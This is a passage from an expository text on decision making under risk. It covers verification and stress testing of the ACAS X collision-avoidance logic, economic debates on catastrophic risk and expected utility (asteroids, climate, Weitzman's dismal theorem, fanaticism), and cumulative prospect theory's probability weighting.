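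h(t) = vt + ½at²,

where v is the initial vertical speed (negative in a descent) and a is a quarter of gravity. From then on, the lowest path is a straight climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Now imagine a disc around the aircraft, shaped like a hockey puck, with a radius of 500 feet and a reach of 100 feet up and down. If the other aircraft stays below or beside the puck all along this lowest path, it is safe, because any other way of obeying takes the pilot higher. An aircraft above the path is not safe, since the pilot might climb into it.

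The team used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that no near collision can happen if every advisory meets this condition. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft, straight horizontal flight, and an intruder (the other aircraft) that never changes its vertical speed. Because the condition is a formula, the team could test each table entry with simple arithmetic instead of simulating its possible futures.

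The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points of a 2015 prototype called run 13. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of the points, or about 15.2 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice failed the condition although another advisory would have met it. The other 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable". This group includes states in which no advisory could meet the condition, such as two aircraft already too close to maneuver, so the share that was provably safe is below 97.7%.

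In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted the unresolvable states separately among about 196 billion points with no earlier advisory in force. They found about 15 billion counterexamples and 10 to 13 billion unresolvable states, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. The table's advice was provably safe at the remaining 85% to 87% of points.

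These percentages are shares of grid points, not collision rates. The grid weights states that almost never occur the same as common ones, and it has more points where the danger is greater. The first check also assumed that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained among the 648 billion points, or at most 0.14%.

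### An advisory that stops a safe climb

In one counterexample from the first check, two aircraft fly head-on, 4,000 feet apart, and close at 180 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, descends at the same rate. The table's advice is "do not climb", and the pilot immediately levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The heights below, calculated from those figures, are in feet above the pilot's starting altitude.

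| Time (seconds) | Horizontal distance (feet) | Intruder | Pilot keeps climbing | Pilot obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,840 | 600 | 600 | 155 |
| 22.2 | 0 | 89 | 1,111 | 155 |

A pilot who ignored the advice would cross the intruder's altitude after 12 seconds, while the aircraft were still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and would pass about 1,000 feet above it. A pilot who follows the advice levels off in the intruder's path and passes 66 feet above it, a near collision.

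Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing. Such an error could produce this advice because, if the aircraft had been due to meet after 12 seconds instead of 22, continuing the climb would have caused a collision and leveling off would have left 445 feet between them.

### Errors in the objective, the model and the search

The first section traced disasters under an optimal policy to a penalty that was too low, a wrong model, or a risk that someone had knowingly accepted. The timing error is an example of a wrong model. Dynamic programming can find the best action for a conflict 12 seconds away, but that action doesn't help if the conflict is actually 22 seconds away.

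The objective includes a penalty for alerts. Jeannin and colleagues say that the designers tolerate some counterexamples because ACAS X is designed to avoid disruptive alerts until they are needed. This may explain an entry in which the intruder is 1,000 feet above the pilot, only 150 feet away horizontally, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table's advice is to do nothing. If the pilot starts climbing in the next second, a later order to descend cannot prevent a near collision, although an immediate order would have. The vertical separation falls to 99.84 feet, just under the limit of 100. If the designers set the penalty with such cases in mind, they accepted this risk, and a better search would find the same policy.

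The grid, however, causes optimization errors. The planner solves the problem exactly at the grid points, but aircraft fly between them, where the software blends the scores of the neighboring points. Suppose that climbing, descending and leveling off score 10, 0 and 7 at one point, and 0, 10 and 7 at the next. Halfway between them the blended scores are 5, 5 and 7, so the software picks leveling off, which was best at neither point. This may be a sensible compromise or a bad mistake, and the blended scores can't be used to tell which. In flight, the policy therefore only approximates the best one for the continuous problem. The altitude grid's spacing grows from 50 feet near the pilot's own altitude to 4,000 feet at the edges. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the grid points, so their proof gives no general guarantee between those points.

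The optimized policy also depends on the model's assumptions about pilots. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier logic assumed a fixed pilot response to every alert, and that deviations from this response can make flights less safe. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, the modeled pilot always takes exactly five seconds to respond. The optimal policy therefore never alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, even though a pilot who responded faster might still avoid it. The model used for ACAS X allows for a wide range of response delays.

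A pilot who responds slowly to collision avoidance advice can create more danger than one who ignores it. Stroeve simulated an encounter in which two descending aircraft turn toward a conflict. If both pilots respond normally, the aircraft pass 659 feet apart vertically, and if one pilot ignores the advice, they still pass 450 feet apart. But if both respond and one is slow, the system reverses its advice to the slow pilot just after that pilot starts to follow it, and the aircraft nearly collide. Across his simulations, pilot behavior usually contributed more to the risk than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS X.

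### How the developers used the counterexamples

The ACAS X team had independently found the unwanted "do not climb" behavior in simulations and began correcting it in a later version. They also turned many counterexamples into test encounters for the complete system, which resolved many of them with later advisories.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitively large penalty during the optimization. They could use the optimized table's advice but replace it whenever it fails the safety condition. Or they could add a penalty in flight, as ACAS X already does near the ground. The first option keeps everything within expected utility, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. It also doesn't help in the unresolvable states, where every advisory gets the same penalty. The second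 option gives the strongest guarantee as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but it adds another decision component to the aircraft.

A proof over all states does not distinguish likely dangers from unlikely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of searching for the likely ones, which treats the search for failures as a separate Markov decision process. A program controls the random events in a simulator, such as how the pilots fly when no advisory is active. It is rewarded for bringing the aircraft close together and for using probable events to do so. Over thousands of trials, it concentrates on the most promising sequences of events.

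The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. These rates do not apply to real flights, because the encounters started in dangerous positions and the program was searching for near collisions. Often the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first advisory. In other cases, a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely above or below. Lee and colleagues observe that ACAS X could intervene earlier in such cases, but only by alerting more often, and they judge the cases too rare to justify that.

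One failure with three aircraft came from the way ACAS X units coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. In this case, all three then got the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. Neither a larger penalty for collisions nor a finer grid would fix this, since the fault lies in the messages. The TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on the problem.

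Although ACAS X was much safer overall, Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They collected 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 such cases, which came from 10 of the starting positions. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could do so, and its next, stronger advisories sent them back toward each other. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft missed each other.

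### Replacing the table with neural networks

The large tables are hard to store on certified aircraft computers, which have little memory. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built a simplified system inspired by ACAS X and trained neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions, to reproduce the scores in its table. Nine small networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. During training, errors that could change the recommended action carried at least 40 times the penalty of harmless ones.

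In the remaining 5.1% of cases, the networks depart from the optimal policy. These departures are optimization errors in the strict sense, but they do not necessarily make the networks unsafe. Julian and Kochenderfer calculated a set containing every state the aircraft could reach under the networks' advice, given limits on the aircraft's acceleration. If that set contains no near collision, the system is safe within those limits. They obtained such proofs for systems that give vertical advice (with an intruder in level flight) and for systems that give turning advice. Some proofs failed under looser acceleration limits. Remedies included reducing the penalty for alerts and adding penalties during flight.

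### Validation and use

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has had a published standard since 2018, and the European standards body EUROCAE revised it in June 2023. For the European regulator's review, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared ACAS Xa with TCAS on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Airlines have been slower to change, and Stroeve's paper, which cites work from 2024, still lists TCAS II version 7.1 as the system in commercial use.

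Stroeve also questions part of the validation. The usual method simulates an encounter with perfect altimeters and adds an altimeter error to the final separation afterward. But an error during the encounter can change the advice the system gives. When he included the errors in the simulation, the estimated chance of a near collision in encounters with turns rose by 63% for ACAS Xa and by 5.6% for TCAS. He suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simpler simulations. Optimization can fit a system to any flaw in the test used to tune it, and hand-written rules are less exposed to this. Even so, ACAS Xa was considerably safer than TCAS in his simulations of turning and climbing aircraft with accurate sensors and standard pilots.

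ACAS Xu, a version for drones, can also advise turns. The combined problem was too large to solve, so the designers optimized vertical and horizontal advice separately. The resulting policy is not the best one in three dimensions. ACAS Xu also gives earlier guidance that keeps drones well apart, but the method used to calculate it doesn't guarantee an optimum.

Stroeve found that strictly following this guidance can cause livelock, in which an aircraft keeps maneuvering without getting past the other one. In his example, two drones converge at 45 degrees at the same speed, and one of them follows the guidance with a 12-second delay. It turns away, turns back toward its route, meets the other drone again and turns away again. The two came no closer than 1.4 kilometers, so this flight would pass a test that counts only near collisions. With a faster drone the livelock disappeared, but the detour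 was still 10.6 kilometers. Part of the cause was that the simulated pilot steered back to the planned course as soon as the guidance permitted.

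## Asteroids and climate change: does expected utility undervalue extinction?

An asteroid 16 kilometers across hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, and the next one could kill everybody. In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) calculated that the expected loss from such an impact is at most about $500 million. They say the Chernobyl nuclear accident cost more than $140 billion. They conclude that a government guided by expected value would do little to prevent human extinction, and that decision theory needs new axioms.

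Their calculation uses figures from a book on catastrophes by the American judge Richard Posner. An impact destroys the world's entire annual output, put at $120 trillion, and the loss repeats every year afterward. A yearly probability of 1 in 100 million turns $120 trillion into an expected $1.2 million. Observations rule out an impact in the next 30 years, so the count starts after that. If δ is today's value of a dollar received next year, the total is

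$1.2 million × δ^30 × (δ / (1 − δ))².

One factor of δ / (1 − δ) adds up the years in which the asteroid may arrive, and the other adds up the years of lost output that follow. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger made similar calculations for global warming, once for a rapid change that costs the United States $2 trillion a year and once for damage that builds up over a century and then fades.

| Discount rate | Asteroid | Rapid warming | Gradual warming |
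|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $500 million | $65 trillion | $9.7 trillion |
| 5% | $92 million | $38 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 10% | $4 million | $18 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

The paper's prose gives the asteroid figure as "$92 billion" at one point, but it should be $92 million. The figure for warming is in the trillions because the calculation treats warming as certain. Expected value therefore gives a strong reason to act on warming, and the complaint applies only to the asteroid.

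### Why the asteroid figure is so small

The $92 million figure is so low mainly because of discounting. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger assume the Earth will last another billion years, during which an impact is almost certain. Without discounting, the average loss would be about 900 million years of output, or roughly $10²³, using the same probabilities and still multiplying them by losses. Someone who finds $92 million absurd may therefore object to a 5% discount rate over millions of years and still accept expected value.

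Even $500 million is not negligible beside the $3.9 million a year that governments were spending on asteroids at the time. At a 3% discount rate, $500 million is worth about as much as $15 million a year forever, so expected value would justify spending nearly four times the actual budget on a program that removed the risk completely. At a 10% rate, expected value would justify less than half a million dollars a year.

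Chichilnisky and Eisenberger's alternative adds a separate cost for extinction. They put this cost at $600 trillion, using a value of only $50,000 per life, and multiply it by a weight of 1 in 100,000 to get $6 billion. They infer that asteroid spending should be a tenth of the $1.7 billion a year then spent on warming, or $170 million. This doesn't follow, because $6 billion is about one eleven-thousandth of the $66 trillion they use for warming, and in that proportion the asteroid budget would be only about $155,000. The $6 billion also stays the same however likely an impact is, so it can't be used to value a telescope that halves the risk. They finally suggest about $30 million a year, because many experts doubt that more could be spent usefully.

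### The axioms and the charge of insensitivity

The case for new axioms rests on a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on these figures. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. In a common modern version there are four:

- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them.
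- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they assigned utilities to outcomes and maximized the average utility. Continuity implies that if C is death and A is better than B by one dollar, the person would accept some nonzero probability of death for the dollar. People take such risks when they cross a busy road to save a dollar, so this implication is less alarming than it sounds.

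Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, argues that expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events". By her definition, a way of ranking options is insensitive if, whenever it puts option x above option y, there is some probability ε (epsilon) such that changing the outcomes of one or both options in events rarer than ε can't reverse the order, however drastic the changes.

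Her proof that expected utility has this property is short. Suppose that no utility is above K or below −K, and that x beats y by a gap of g in expected utility. A change in an event with probability below ε moves the expected utility of either option by less than 2Kε. If ε = g/6K, each option moves by less than a third of the gap, so x stays ahead. With utilities between −1,000 and 1,000 and a gap of 3, the threshold is 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. (The proof leaves some slack, since g/4K, or about 1 in 1,333, would also do.)

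The threshold of 1 in 2,000 applies to only one pair of options, so the theory doesn't imply that every smaller risk can be ignored. If the gap is 0.003, the threshold drops to 1 in 2 million. If two plans differ only in what happens when an asteroid hits, an event with probability p, the gap between them is at most 2Kp and the threshold is at most a third of p. The probability of a hit is therefore always above the threshold for that choice. The lemma does imply that a sufficiently rare event can't outweigh a given advantage elsewhere, but this isn't obviously a defect.

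In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) proves that a ranking of options is insensitive to rare events exactly when it meets a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity. The condition concerns any series of ever narrower events that shrinks to nothing, such as impacts by asteroids wider than 10 kilometers, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. If option x is better than option y, then changing the outcomes of events far enough along the series must leave x better. Rejecting insensitivity therefore means accepting that, for some pair of options, changing the outcomes of events can reverse the choice however close to zero their probability is.

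The lemma also needs bounded utility. If utilities have no lower limit, there is no K and no threshold, because a bad enough rare outcome can always reverse the ranking. For example, a one-in-a-billion event reverses a gap of 3 if it lowers the utility of x by 4 billion.

Chichilnisky assumes that utility has an upper bound in order to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox. In that game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. A bound on utility makes the game's value finite. Chichilnisky notes that logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound, also makes the value of this game finite.

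She also offers practical evidence, calculating that if all the irrigation water and farm produce in the United States disappeared, gross domestic product would fall by at most 2.5%. But this calculation doesn't involve probability. The figure is small because it reflects the low market price of food when food is plentiful, and a starving country would pay far more. The example is therefore a disaster with too small a penalty, the problem described in the first section.

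### A separate term for extreme events

Chichilnisky's replacement has three axioms. The ranking must be linear and continuous in utilities, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent ones. Expected utility with a bound meets the first and third. She proves that every ranking that meets all three is a weighted sum of expected utility and a second term, a "purely finitely additive measure". If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, her example is

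W = λ × Σ p(s) u(s) + (1 − λ) × the limit of u(s) as s grows,

where λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1, p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(s) is the utility in that state.

Suppose higher-numbered states stand for larger asteroids and λ is 0.9. A shield protects against all of them but uses up 1 unit of utility, so utility is 99 in every state. Without the shield, utility is 100 for asteroids up to some size and 0 for larger ones. An expected-utility maximizer chooses the shield if the chance of a larger asteroid is more than 1%. Under Chichilnisky's criterion, the shield scores 99 and having no shield scores at most 90, however improbable the larger asteroids are. The planner would give up as much as 10 units of utility to avoid a risk of one in a trillion, and about the same if the risk were a trillion times smaller. This is close to the minimax planning in the airline example,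 which also disregards probability. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger describe the criterion as equivalent to maximizing expected utility subject to a limit on the loss in a catastrophe.

The limit depends only on what happens infinitely far along the list, so a disaster confined to the first billion states doesn't affect it. If the list is finite, as in the aircraft table, the second term is zero and only expected utility remains. A planner who enters "extinction by asteroid" as one state with a probability of 1 in 100 million therefore gets the same answer as with expected utility alone. The $600 trillion in the asteroid calculation is a fixed charge that doesn't follow from the theorem.

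Chichilnisky's practical example is an electric utility, such as Con Edison in New York, that wants high output and a low probability of a blackout. She says that a criterion combining the two would satisfy her axioms. But if the company subtracts c units for every unit of blackout probability, it maximizes

expected output − c × P(blackout) = the expected value of (output, minus c if there is a blackout).

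The right-hand side is an expected utility. The company has assigned a penalty to blackouts, just as the owner of the mail robot assigned one to falls. By Chichilnisky's own lemma, the rule is insensitive to rare events whenever output is bounded.

Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, objects that Chichilnisky's second term violates countable additivity. Under this rule of ordinary probability, if an event consists of infinitely many separate cases that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The second term works like a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each ticket has zero chance of winning, yet some ticket must win. Hammond conjectures that decision theory can deal with catastrophes without giving up countable additivity, by combining three ideas.

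He starts with a critical probability, above which no amount of money makes up for a further increase in risk. Expected utility theory allows this. If a person's utility is 80 now, could reach at most 100 with unlimited income, and would be 0 in a catastrophe, then no payment can compensate them for a risk above 20%. For very rare events, he proposes infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They only break ties between options with equal ordinary expected utility. They would give the asteroid no extra weight, since its probability of 1 in 100 million is an ordinary number.

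Hammond's third idea addresses events missing from the model. He describes "enlivened" decision trees, in which the decision maker expects to revise the model later and treats the future value of each present choice as uncertain. This is relevant to cases like the robot whose map has no stairs. Hammond leaves the combined theory to future research.

### The Allais paradox

Chichilnisky also claims that her axioms resolve the Allais paradox, which the first section introduced as a pattern of choices that no assignment of utilities can fit. She uses a version from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars:

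| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 33 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 34 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 35 to 100 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

In their experiment, 82% of people chose B over A, and 83% chose C over D. (Chichilnisky's paper says 82% chose A, but its statement that at least 65% chose both B and C is correct only if 82% chose B.) On the first 34 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 66, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

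Chichilnisky subtracts an extra amount for the 1% chance of nothing in gamble A. That would explain the choices, but her criterion doesn't produce the extra amount. There are only 100 tickets, so a term for infinitely remote states doesn't apply. Her first axiom also requires the ranking to be linear in utilities, which forces the difference in value between B and A to equal the difference between D and C. People who choose B and C violate independence, but the axiom Chichilnisky gives up is monotone continuity. A theory that accommodates these choices has to relax independence, as risk-weighted expected utility does, or replace the stated probabilities with decision weights.

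It is also doubtful that people are especially averse to catastrophes. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* reviews studies from psychology, behavioral economics and the decision sciences, and finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. It defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two risks with the same average loss, such as 100 certain deaths over a 10% chance of 1,000. This finding weakens Chichilnisky's argument that expected utility conflicts with how people judge catastrophes, though people's judgments may not be the right standard for policy anyway.

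### How much a person may give up to avoid a catastrophe

Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, made a related complaint in terms of budgets. They showed that expected utility puts an upper limit on the share of utility that anyone may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that the limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. A simple version is easy to derive. Give the catastrophe a utility of 0 and normal life a utility of U. Without protection, expected utility is (1 − p)U. If complete protection costs a share s of utility, it leaves (1 − s)U for certain. Protection is worth buying only if

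(1 − s)U ≥ (1 − p)U, which means s ≤ p.

To avoid a risk of 1 in 1,000, a person may give up at most a thousandth of their utility. Ayres and Sandilya conclude that maximizing expected utility can leave people exposed to catastrophes they could have avoided at relatively low cost. They see prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, as a more flexible alternative.

However, a thousandth of a person's utility can be worth a lot of money. Suppose utility is 100 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a share of its present level. Utility is 99 now and falls to zero, representing death, at 1% of present consumption. Giving up a thousandth of present utility then means cutting consumption by about 9%. If death instead comes at 0.1% of present consumption, so that utility is 1,000 − 1/c, giving up a thousandth means cutting consumption by half. The budget allowed by a 1 in 1,000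 limit on utility therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued over the same dependence on the worst outcome, though here the worry is that tiny probabilities count for too much. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee people two centuries from now one more unit. The answer is proportional to the expected value of C^(−η), the marginal utility of future consumption C. Today's consumption is set to 1, and η (eta) measures risk aversion. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

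Weitzman writes future consumption as C = e^Y, so that Y measures growth. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected marginal utility is finite:

E[e^(−ηY)] = e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2).

But economists have to estimate σ from a limited record. Once they allow for errors in the estimate, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution. The two are almost the same in the middle, but in the tail the t distribution's probabilities shrink only like a power of the distance from the center, while marginal utility grows exponentially as Y falls. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so average marginal utility is infinite. No finite amount of data changes this, because even a long record contains few extreme disasters.

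To get a usable number, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption. He ties it to the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption when this value is 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at the floor adds 1 to expected marginal utility with the higher floor and 100 with the lower one, where the marginal utility of consumption today is 1. Under the dismal theorem, as the value of a statistical life rises without limit, so does the amount people today should give up for a guaranteed unit of future consumption. The analysis therefore depends on this value, which Weitzman admits nobody knows well when the life at stake is that of a civilization.

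His climate figures are deliberately rough, and he calls them "wildly uncertain". Drawing on 22 studies and allowing for gases released by thawing soils, he assumes that doubling greenhouse gases carries a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of warming, but its measure leaves out some of the slow feedbacks he considered.

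### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), considers an asteroid that costs $10 trillion to deflect. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even when the chance of an impact is 10⁻²⁰, or 10 to the power of minus one million. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

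Nordhaus also tests whether extreme disasters are frequent enough in reality to cause the problem. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of normal shrinks like c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite as long as risk aversion η is below k + 1. Using output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, Nordhaus found that output fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1% of them. He estimated k at around 4 for disasters in general and 2.36 for declines of more than 70%. With k = 3, he argues, η would have to be at least 4 for the problem to arise, which is higher than people normally show.

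That is the correct threshold for expected utility. Weitzman's theorem concerns expected marginal utility, which becomes infinite at a lower value of η, when η reaches k. With the usual η of 2 and an estimated k of 2.36 for the worst disasters, the margin is only 0.36, which is less than the estimate's standard error of 0.75. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid. If the whole planet's climate collapsed, there would be no such outside help.

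Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to argue that warming from doubled carbon dioxide can't exceed about 12°C. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) responds to Nordhaus's earlier paper that a limit on temperature wouldn't limit the harm, since nobody knows what such temperatures would do. He agrees that cutting off the tail or changing the utility function easily removes the infinity, but the result then depends on where the cut is made, and economists have little basis for choosing. He wants them to report this openly. He doesn't conclude that the world must take drastic steps at once, but he rejects waiting to see how bad things get, because about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

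Nordhaus's best point may be that the dismal theorem doesn't include policies, while a decision depends on the difference an action makes. If no available action prevents the very worst impacts, they reduce expected utility by the same amount under every policy and don't affect which one is best. If the expected loss is infinite with or without a carbon tax, it can't help us decide whether to adopt the tax, much as the agents in the first section couldn't choose between two policies that both scored minus infinity.

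Other economists keep expected utility and study several disasters together. Martin and Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that society should pay more to eliminate any one catastrophe when others are also possible. The others make future people poorer on average, so whatever is saved is worth more to them. A calculation that treats the asteroid as the only threat leaves out this effect.

### Fanaticism

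Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it recommends giving up any certain benefit for any nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Expected utility theory is fanatical when utility has no upper bound. It recommends giving up a certain cure for a terrible disease for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something good enough. When utility has no lower bound, the theory has the same problem with threats, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

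Bounded utility prevents this, but it has a drawback, which the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate with a series of trades. Someone starts with a guaranteed prize and is repeatedly offered a trade that makes the prize vastly better but cuts the chance of winning by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks worth taking. After 2,000 of them, the chance is about 1 in 500 million. Someone who accepts every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer that long shot to the original guaranteed prize. Someone with bounded utility stops earlier. Once the prize has more than 99% of the maximum utility, no improvement can make up for losing 1% of the chance. Refusing the trade looks too timid, especially if the better prize is the survival of many more people.

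Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but the decision then depends on the period over which one measures the risk. An impact with a probability of 1 in 100 million a year has a probability of about 1 in 36 billion a day. A planner with a cutoff of 1 in 10 billion would therefore consider the asteroid when making decisions yearly but ignore it when making them daily.

The threshold in Chichilnisky's lemma, g/6K, is positive when utility has a bound K, and it shrinks toward zero as K rises. She objects that some probabilities are too small to reverse a given choice, while critics of fanaticism object to a theory in which no probability is too small to do so. Raising K weakens her objection but strengthens theirs, so no value of K can satisfy both.

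*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a way to keep unbounded utilities. Infinite expected values can hide differences between gambles. A St. Petersburg game and a 50% chance of the same game both have an expected value of infinity, even though the full game is plainly better. Many decision theorists therefore reject unbounded utilities as irrational, while others rank such gambles without giving them numerical values. The paper instead assigns different infinite numbers to different gambles. If the largest prize in the St. Petersburg game is N dollars, the average is log₂ N dollars, and the paper gives the full game the value log₂ ω, where ω (omega) is an infinite number. A 50% chance of the game is then worth exactly half as much. The continuity axiom fails on this scale, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing is worth more than any finite prize.

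## Insurance against a stated risk: how people weight probabilities they are told

Suppose a person can pay 15 today or accept a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so someone who values a gamble at its average would not pay, but many people do. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, use this choice to contrast human behavior with expected utility theory. On their reading, the theory recommends refusing to pay. That follows if utility is linear in money, but some other utility functions favor paying. A person with logarithmic utility who owns 1,500 should pay, because the loss would take two thirds of it. With 50,000, the same person should pay at most about 10.10. Logarithmic utility can therefore explain paying only for people who could lose a large part of what they own.

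Psychologists explain the other purchases by probability weighting. The buyer knows the risk is 1% but chooses as if it were larger. The number that replaces the stated probability is called the decision weight.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The most widely used formulas for decision weights come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, who revised their earlier account of how people choose and called the new version cumulative prospect theory (CPT). In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, instead of as levels of wealth. With the median estimates from their experiment, the value of a change x is

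v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent below 1 means that each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion: a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weight of a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, every weight would equal the stated probability.

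| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

For the insurance choice, the two sides are:

- paying: 2.25 × 15^0.88 = 2.25 × 10.8
- taking the risk: 2.25 × 0.0397 × 1,000^0.88 = 2.25 × 17.3

The loss-aversion factor appears on both sides and cancels. Paying is the smaller harm, and the person would pay up to about 25.5. This willingness comes entirely from the decision weight. The value function alone makes people reluctant to insure, because the thousandth dollar lost hurts less than the first. If the weight were exactly 0.01, the person would pay at most about 5.3, roughly half the expected loss.

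The theory is called cumulative because of how it weights gambles with several outcomes. The 1979 version weighted each probability separately. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and another 1% chance of losing 999. The two losses have a total weight of 0.079, while a plain 2% chance of losing 1,000 has a weight of 0.062. Someone using these weights would choose the plain gamble, although it is never better and can be worse. The 1992 version ranks losses from the worst upward. The worst loss gets a weight of w(0.01), or 0.040, and the next gets w(0.02) − w(0.01), or 0.023. For gains, the ranking starts from the best.

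### The certainty effect

The weighting curve is steep at both ends. Raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 11% adds 0.009 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.088, about ten times as much. This stronger response to the step that makes the prize certain is called the certainty effect. It also applies to insurance, where cutting a risk from 1% to zero reduces its weight by 0.040, but cutting it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by only 0.010.

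In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiments, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. People who maximize expected utility wouldn't switch, because dividing both chances by the same number doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

The same effect explains the choices about the hundred tickets in the previous section, where most people preferred B, the certain 2,400, to A, but also preferred C to D. With the 1992 estimates, B scores 943 and A 871, while C scores 327 and D 320. The same set of weights therefore fits both choices, which expected utility can't do with any utility function.

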